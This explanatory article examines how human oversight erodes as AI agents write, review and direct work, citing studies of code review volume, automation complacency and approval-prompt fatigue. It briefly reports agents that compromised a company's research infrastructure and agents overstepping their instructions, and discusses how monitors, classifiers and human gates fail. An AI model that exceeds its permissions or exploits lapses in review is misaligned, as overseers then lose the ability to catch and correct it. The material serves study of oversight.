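# How human oversight of AI erodes as AI systems take over review and direction of work

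## What does it mean for people to oversee work done by AI?

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise AI systems and can notice and correct problems. Laws, company policies and technical guidelines often require it, especially where mistakes could injure people or violate their rights. Oversight was easiest to picture when an AI system produced a single output, such as a risk score, that a person could accept or reject. AI systems now write much of the code, research and analysis that organisations produce, and increasingly they also check that work and propose what to do next. People usually keep the formal right to approve or stop the work, but they need attention, skill, time and information to use that right well.

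Much of the evidence comes from software development, which has its own terms. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the main version. An *approval prompt* is an agent's request for a person's permission before it takes an action, such as deleting a file.

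### One team at four stages

Suppose six engineers maintain an online shop's billing software. One of them, Marta, is the named reviewer, and company rules require her approval before any change reaches customers.

At the first stage, an AI tool suggests the next few lines of code as an engineer types, and the engineer accepts, edits or ignores them. People still design the program and decide on every line. When Marta reviews a pull request, its author can explain each choice, and Marta, who writes billing code herself, can usually tell whether the explanation is sound.

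At the second stage, AI writes the code. For example, an engineer asks for a feature that lets customers split a payment between two cards, and an agent reads the existing program, edits a dozen files, runs the tests and opens a pull request. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who worked this way, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits and standing instructions before the agent started, planned the task with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing, which they found harder than reviewing their own code. One described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level" and had needed a good deal of time just to change a font size. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed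 21 experienced users, of whom 13 feared subtle bugs that pass review and 12 feared losing their own understanding of the code. Both samples are small and consist mostly of heavy users, so they show what kinds of difficulty exist but are weak evidence of how common each one is.

At the third stage, AI also reviews the code. An *AI reviewer*, a system that checks the work of another AI system or of a person, reads every pull request and sends faults back to the coding agent. Marta receives a short summary of each change and opens only the changes that the AI reviewer rates as risky. She still approves every change, but most of what she knows about the program now comes from summaries. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the companies that build the most advanced AI, where staff review a small part of the agents' work, usually after layers of other agents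 have checked it.

At the fourth stage, AI proposes what to build. Every Monday an agent reads the customer complaints, error logs and sales figures and gives the team a ranked list of projects. The engineers know the shop's goals and monthly totals and can add their own projects, but they don't know what the agent left off the list. To find out, they would have to read the complaints, logs and sales figures themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* predicts that oversight will weaken as the tasks people hand over become more abstract, and choosing priorities is about the most abstract work this team does.

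Marta's formal right is the same at all four stages. Real teams do not go through the stages in such a neat order. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who read and approved every line of agent-written code and another who was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### Oversight, control, review and direction

*Oversight* means understanding a process well enough, and having enough power over it, to notice and correct what goes wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight of AI research and development as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. An engineer lacks oversight if they see a flaw but cannot stop the release, or if they can stop it but don't know when they should.

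*Review* means checking finished or proposed work before it takes effect, and *direction* means choosing goals, priorities and next steps. Marta's team hands over much of its review at the third stage and much of its direction at the fourth.

*Effective control* is the ability to change an outcome for one's own reasons, as opposed to the formal right to do so. Suppose Marta approves a change because the AI reviewer recommended it, and would have rejected it if the reviewer had recommended against it. She makes the decision, but the outcome depends on the AI reviewer's judgement rather than hers. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" apply a related test to the AI system itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a person's reason only if the system would have behaved differently had the reason been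 different.

Authors define oversight differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that act before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for governance and for checks after the fact. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to define oversight more broadly, including both monitoring a system and intervening in it. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person's approval of a pull request is not by itself evidence of oversight.

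### In, on and over the loop

The usual phrase for human oversight of AI, "human in the loop", covers many different roles. The person may approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch a stream of actions or investigate an accident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that each role comes with different information and a different workload.

Someone *in the loop* must act before the process can produce a result. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate. Marta is in the loop because she must approve each pull request, and so is anyone who receives an approval prompt. Someone *on the loop* is more like a switch, because the system runs by default while the person watches and can step in. Marta would be on the loop if changes went live after an hour unless she vetoed them. Someone *over the loop* sets goals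 and limits in advance and checks the overall results afterwards. Marta might forbid agents to touch the refund code, require them to stop and ask when error rates pass a threshold, and review the week's failed payments each Friday.

According to Baum and Laux, a well-prepared person with a veto may be a better safeguard than a gate where someone must click "approve" for every decision and does so without judgement. That person is necessary to the process, but this alone does not make them an overseer. A gate can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request for approval that follows an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action of an agent that runs long and complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions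 at defined points, which depend on how risky and how reversible an action is, and fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

Watching an agent as it works also has problems. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that correcting an agent midway was unreliable, so they usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. At the top level, the user is an "observer" who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise take part. Manheim and Homewood doubt that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is meaningful, because even the people developing such software often do not understand what a change will affect. They see more promise in tests and formal guarantees. Reviewers have more time with a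 pull request, but the extra time helps only if they can work out the consequences of the change.

Baum and colleagues argue for working over the loop as a complement to stepping in. Checking each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and checking only totals is too coarse, since some harms become visible only after many small actions have added up. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to write down rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, inspect the logs and the agent's justifications afterwards, and revise the rules based on what they find. Writing the instructions down is the hard part. A manager who delegates to a colleague can rely on years of shared training and can ask whether the colleague sees why something matters. With an agent, there is no guarantee that such a conversation will correct a misunderstanding, so people have to spell out their reasons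 in advance, and Marta will protect the refund code only if she has foreseen trouble there.

### What an effective overseer needs

No position is enough on its own to make Marta an effective overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions that an overseer has to meet. Marta can fail to meet any of them while her name still appears on every approval.

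Marta needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or making decisions that the workplace ignores by default. Marta has only a pseudo-option if product managers routinely overrule her rejections to meet a release date, or if the agent has already altered customer records by the time she sees its request.

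She also needs *epistemic access*, which means enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. Suppose an agent rewrites how the shop rounds foreign currencies, and the change is labelled "clean-up". Marta, who has not written billing code for a year, sees no reason to open the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop". It cites Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation" (1983) as an early account of how the necessary skill fades.

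*Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. People can lose it when they are exhausted, or when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. By her fortieth pull request of the day, Marta may intend to read closely and still not manage it.

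The remaining condition is *fitting intentions*, which means that an overseer has to want to reduce the risks. Other duties can get in the way. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must keep an AI system's selections fair but also invite only the most suitable candidates. Anyone who uses an agent is in a similar position because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, they supervise the agent while also wanting it to get their own work done. If Marta's bonus depends on the number of features the team delivers, every rejection costs her money. Accountability can also backfire, because a person who must file a report after each override may let a bad output pass to avoid justifying the intervention.

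Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given use requires. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On that view, a reviewer who lacks any one of them is not morally responsible for the failure she was there to prevent, even though the records show her approval. Gaube and colleagues describe the same mismatch in organisations, where badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm and so creates an illusion of control.

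### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define *oversight demand* as the amount of oversight a process needs, and the *oversight gap* as the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually achieve. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to oversee, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. People may leave some of this capacity unused because of cost or negligence. Chan and colleagues also propose metrics for all three quantities, which concern AI research and development but apply equally well to Marta's team.

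An example with invented numbers shows how they interact. At the first stage, the team produces 12 pull requests a week, each needing an hour of careful review. It has 15 hours available and does all 12 hours of review, so there is no gap. Once agents write the code, 40 pull requests arrive each week and demand rises to 40 hours. The engineers write less code, so their capacity for review doubles to 30 hours, but they spend only 20 of those hours on review and the other 10 on launching new features. The gap is now 20 hours, even though people review more than before. The team lacks the capacity for 10 of those hours and chose to spend the other 10 on features. Hours are a crude measure, since an hour of review is less effective when the reviewer no longer understands the code.

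Automation could also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can free people for oversight by taking over routine coding and experiments. Agents leave logs, written reasoning and other traces that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and an employer can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human staff. Automated research might also produce better or cheaper oversight tools. If AI systems come to make fewer errors than people do, the need for oversight also falls.

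However, the results of AI research may be harder for people to understand, and its errors harder to spot. Companies may employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to oversee the work and could put decisions about dangerous capabilities in the hands of very few. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from hands-on work, or give agents instructions without supervising them, and faster progress may leave them less time to think. The need for oversight could also grow, because AI systems might make more errors than people, they produce more work to review in the same time, and each decision may carry higher stakes if progress speeds up.

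Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be larger, and they call for data. But several of the effects that could help depend on what people choose to do. Freed time narrows the gap only if organisations spend it on oversight, and they could instead spend it on building more capable AI, which would increase the demand for oversight. Logs help only if somebody reads them. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and many relied on its plan as a faithful account of what it had done. The researchers suspect that the developers could work this way because they gave agents small, simple tasks. If so, the same habits would be riskier with longer tasks.

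### Erosion and seizure

Nothing described so far involves an AI system disobeying anyone. In public discussion, "loss of control" often means something more dramatic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), separated "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which people delegate decisions or stop overseeing the systems. An agent that disabled Marta's veto would be seizing control. Control also erodes if the team lets the veto lapse because nobody has used it for months, or decides that careful review costs too much, even if the agents do nothing wrong.

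When human oversight erodes, an AI system can seize control more easily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that handing work to agents creates openings for agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and makes people less able to catch them. But erosion and seizure are different events with different remedies, and erosion can do damage even if no AI system seizes control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

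Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. Marta's team gives up very little when agents choose variable names, but more when an agent chooses next month's projects. Whether that amounts to a loss of control depends on whether the engineers would notice if the projects stopped serving the shop, and whether they could still change course.

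## How much of the work and its review has already passed to AI?

Marta's team is invented, but much of what happens to it has already happened at the companies that build the most advanced AI. By mid-2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is harder to tell how much of the review AI has taken over, because a person can approve a pull request without reading it.

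### Who writes the code

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. These figures cover only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which also include scripts and experiments.

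The typical Anthropic engineer also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

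METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For oversight, though, the eightfold figure matters most, because someone has to review the extra lines whether or not they make the company more productive.

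Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026). The figure is one of a set of measures introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also cover the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) dates the figure to August and explains that "leads" comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. The 26% is therefore the share of work that Claude led while people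 kept the formal right to approve it, and it doesn't measure how often they had effective control.

Bodkin and colleagues cite comparable figures for Google and OpenAI, both from statements by executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at 80%. The companies may be counting different things, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking them.

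Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. Running time is a poor guide to output, and the agents still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. By their own accounts, these companies have handed AI much more of the writing than of the direction.

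Other programmers are moving the same way, though perhaps less quickly. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. On GitHub, which hosts most of the world's shared code, users and their agents made roughly a billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, according to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5% of public commits to Anthropic's coding agent alone.

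### Who reviews it

Public projects on GitHub keep a record of who commented on each pull request. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues used these records in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) to study 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects. For 84% of them, the records showed no review by a person. Most of these had no recorded review, and only agents had reviewed the rest.

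That figure needs some care, because Duma and colleagues also looked at a smaller group of projects that received pull requests from both agents and people:

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by agents | Some human participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Written by agents, projects with both | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
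| Written by people, projects with both | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

These shares are calculated from the study's counts. The study's text once gives the share of reviewed pull requests with both human and agent reviewers as 40.34%, but the counts work out to 31.09%.

In projects where both people and agents wrote code, people took part about equally often whoever had written it. The 84% is therefore weak evidence that people neglect agents' work in particular. Much of it seems to reflect which projects the agents were working on. The last row also shows that agents were the only recorded reviewers of more than a third of the pull requests that people wrote, so AI review has spread well beyond AI-written code.

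The larger difference is in what people did when they took part. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 26% of human comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on the human-written ones. Most of the remaining comments count as human review in the study, including "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The share of agent-written changes that a person judged on their merits could therefore be lower than 16%. It could also be higher, since a maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues count such changes as unreviewed because they can't distinguish them from changes merged without review, and they warn against treating their results as definitive evidence of reduced oversight.

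Bodkin and colleagues come closer to measuring how thoroughly people review. Their October 2026 paper compares pull requests in 2,135 open-source AI repositories from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. Where they detected no AI use, the share of merged pull requests that another person had formally reviewed stayed near 80%. But reviewers wrote less about the code. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 they left 1.8 (46% of the earlier rate) where no AI use was detected and 1.4 (36%) where it was. The two groups are not cleanly separate, since many programmers use AI in ways that leave no trace.

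Part of this fall comes from changes getting larger. Bodkin and colleagues count every changed line, including those in files that ordinary software generates and nobody is expected to read. Their monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by much less, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may also have less to say if the code has improved or if an AI reviewer has already pointed out its faults. Still, people are commenting somewhat less on much larger changes, and a manager who tracked only the share of pull requests with a human review would have missed this.

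Companies' private code leaves no public record, so outsiders depend on what staff report. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. The survey drew 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if review looks like a problem. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written.

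Yet 82% also said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. The survey relies on organisations' own accounts of their practice and would count a silent approval as a review, whereas Duma and colleagues would not. This helps explain the apparent contradiction with the GitHub figures. A review by hand can also be shallow. According to Kerner, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system.

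### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose that Marta can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour, though the real speed depends on the code and the reader. If a colleague produces 100 lines a day, she needs 20 minutes to review them. If the colleague's output grows as it did for the open-source contributors, she needs almost an hour. With Anthropic's eightfold increase, she needs 2 hours and 40 minutes to read 800 lines. After a second eightfold increase, she would need more than 21 hours to read the 6,400 lines that one colleague's agents produce in a day.

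Some of those lines need little attention, and better tools could help her read faster. But to get through 6,400 lines in the original 20 minutes, she would have to read 64 times as fast.

*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, describes how one slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a feature used to take Marta's team ten hours, eight for writing and two for review. If agents make the writing eight times as fast, it takes one hour and the whole feature takes three, so the team works only about 3.3 times as fast as before. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would limit the team to working five times as fast.

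Review used to take a fifth of the team's time on a feature and now takes two-thirds. Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its staff and their agents produced more code.

The formula also shows why cutting review is tempting. If Marta spends 15 minutes reviewing the feature instead of two hours, it takes an hour and a quarter in total, and the team gets its full eightfold gain. The calculation leaves out the faults she would have found in the other hour and three-quarters.

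In economic terms, writing and checking are complements, so when one becomes cheap, the other becomes the scarce input. Catalini and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly while people's capacity to verify the results does not keep up. The cost of writing code also used to act as a check. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time was expensive. Now, he said, anyone can turn an idea into code, and "review is the only gate left". Gill has a commercial interest in this claim, but Anthropic describes something similar among its own staff, who now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

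Some work is easier to verify than other work. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a piece of training code, and automatic checks confirm that the faster version still works correctly. An automatic test can also confirm that Marta's shop charges the right amount when a customer splits a payment between two cards, but it can't determine whether the shop should have built that feature or whether the refund rules treat customers fairly. People's time is scarcest for these questions, and a team that uses all its review hours to read code has none left for them.

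### Slow down, sample, skim or delegate

An organisation whose agents write more than its people can read could slow the agents to its reviewers' pace, which would maintain its standard of review but give up most of the speed it had gained. Companies sometimes slow down for safety. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused for two weeks one type of training on its latest models intended for release.

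However, slowing one activity may not slow the whole company. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. According to OpenAI, increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Similarly, if Marta's team limited the number of pull requests, the engineers might assign their agents to work that nobody reviews.

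Another option is to review only some changes. Gill told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review, and he would send changes to payments, access rights or databases to an engineer who owns that area. This works only if the team can tell which changes are risky. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look. Marta could instead choose changes at random, but she would miss most faults. If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty and she reads 100 at random, she will see one faulty change on average, and the other nine will reach customers however carefully she reads. Random samples are better suited to finding widespread problems. Bodkin and colleagues propose using them for this purpose, in audits of whether staff understand their own projects.

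Reviewers can also keep looking at every item but spend less time on each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to flag tests and treatments that the company did not accept for a patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

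Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the software only matched codes after patients had received treatment. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, but the case still resembles Marta's situation. Many US states require a doctor to review medical denials, and a doctor's name was on every one of these. But the software proposed denials so quickly that the doctors could keep up only by not reading the files.

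AI now also does some of the review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they can merge. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." How much oversight a team loses depends on which faults the AI reviewer misses and what people still check. It also becomes less clear who answers for the result. LeadDev asked survey respondents who would be accountable if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. According to Kerner, 48% chose the person who had requested the change, and 14% the person who had approved it.

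Organisations can combine these responses, and many already do, but competition makes slowing down the least attractive of them. In the ten-hour example, a company that keeps its two hours of review delivers a feature in three hours, while a rival that skims for 15 minutes delivers it in an hour and a quarter. Customers see the earlier release straight away, but a fault that the rival missed may not surface for months, and its consequences may fall on someone else. Many companies would not have the numbers to compare. Kerner reports that 30% of respondents' organisations track how much AI they use, but only 22% track the defects that reach production.

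Anthropic similarly argues that if one leading developer paused alone, the pause would mainly change who is in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The pressure is weaker where faults are expensive and come to light quickly. A payment company that loses money within hours of a bad release has good reason to pay for careful reading, as does a supplier whose customers ask for proof of it. The bottleneck also gives companies a reason to invest in better tests and more readable code. But if faults surface late or are hard to trace, Marta's two hours visibly delay every feature, while the cost of what a 15-minute review misses may never appear in the accounts.

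## Why do people stop checking what a machine usually gets right?

People review less carefully partly because of deadlines and competition, but they also check less when nobody is hurrying them. Marta could have a whole afternoon for one pull request and still read it carelessly because the last two hundred were fine. Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and plant operators long before engineers began approving AI agents' commands.

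### Watching for rare failures

The longer people watch for rare signals, the more of them they tend to miss. This *vigilance decline* occurs when people monitor computer networks for intrusions, drive partly automated trains or supervise industrial processes. Such work is monotonous but demands constant attention.

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some people the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low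 and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so boredom alone does not explain the result. People with several tasks seem to have shifted their attention to the ones that needed it, and had no reason to shift it back when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Marta's situation is more like theirs, since she answers messages and writes her own code while the agents work.

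Experience does little to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevented *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checking. This bias leads to errors of omission, as when Marta skips a file because the AI reviewer didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when she approves a harmful rewrite because the AI reviewer recommended it.

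People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring. An approval prompt always shows the agent's answer first. So Marta looks for a reason to reject it, though she might have chosen something quite different if she had started from the problem.

In visual searches such as baggage screening, rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets. Some of this is sensible inference. Suppose 80% of dangerous commands look odd in some way, and so do 5% of harmless ones. If 7 commands in 18 are dangerous, an odd-looking command is dangerous 91% of the time, and anyone would stop to read it. If only 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, an odd-looking command is dangerous less than 2% of the time. Marta would see about 62 false alarms for every real one, and by then she might no longer notice the odd look.

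### A better machine and a less careful reviewer

If people check less because a machine is usually right, then improving the machine should make them check even less. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, worked out when this could make the final decisions worse. In his model, a recruiter sees a machine's score *s* for a job candidate, between 0 and 1. The recruiter can follow the score or pay a cost *C* to find out whether the candidate is good. If *p* is the share of good candidates and *a* is the machine's precision, the probability that this candidate is good is

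*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) / [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the recruiter checks only when this probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise machine pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, and the recruiter checks fewer candidates. If half the candidates are good and a check costs 0.1, the model gives these results for precisions of 2, 3 and 5:

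| Accuracy of the machine alone | Candidates decided without a check | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

The middle machine is better than the first, yet it leads to more wrong decisions. The recruiter is still better off with it, because the combined cost of checks and mistakes falls by more than a third. To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumed that a check always reveals the truth. This assumption makes the recruiter and the weaker machine look better than they are.

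He then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's actual skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect tool, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or none, and told them how accurate their tool was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the tool, getting feedback after each. The remaining 32 counted towards the results. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

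Recruiters with the 75% tool spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the tool less often than those with the 85% tool. They also scored higher on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of this advantage.

The evidence that people put in less effort is stronger than the evidence that they make worse decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the experiment's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The figures for the two tools are nearly equal, and the statistical evidence for a difference comes from the confidence measure, where it only just passed the usual threshold. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more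 optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also notes that the better tool would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed it, so they lost about ten points by overriding it in the wrong places. Less checking makes decisions worse only where the person's checks would have improved them.

### One dangerous command among many

Approving an agent's commands has both features, because the agent is usually right and dangerous commands are very rare. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026 the company changed the default on most of its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which the decision is made by a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the experiment the company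 used to support this change.

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to write code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. A classifier given the same commands blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. Another 110 would have passed both. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

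The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably lowered their score. They would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, whereas Marta would have to explain to customers why their payment records were gone. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was obvious, which should have raised their score. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

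The fall from 17% to 5% may also have causes other than fatigue. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more hasty people as well as more tired ones. Most of the failure was present before fatigue could build up, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session.

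Anthropic had an interest in the result, because auto mode lets agents run longer without interruption, and the company reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. It also compared the classifier with typical users who click through prompts, an easier standard to beat than careful readers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged in that post that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the point about fatigue but noted the 11% of commands that the classifier let through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims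 about resisting attacks. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that flaws in the design of the comparison are unlikely to reverse it, but it does not establish that a classifier can take over the human role.

People can do much better at catching dangerous actions when those actions are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those 7. The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and commands, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone. But Yan's participants had reason to keep looking because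 they met a bad action every few prompts, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session.

### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because if 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts.

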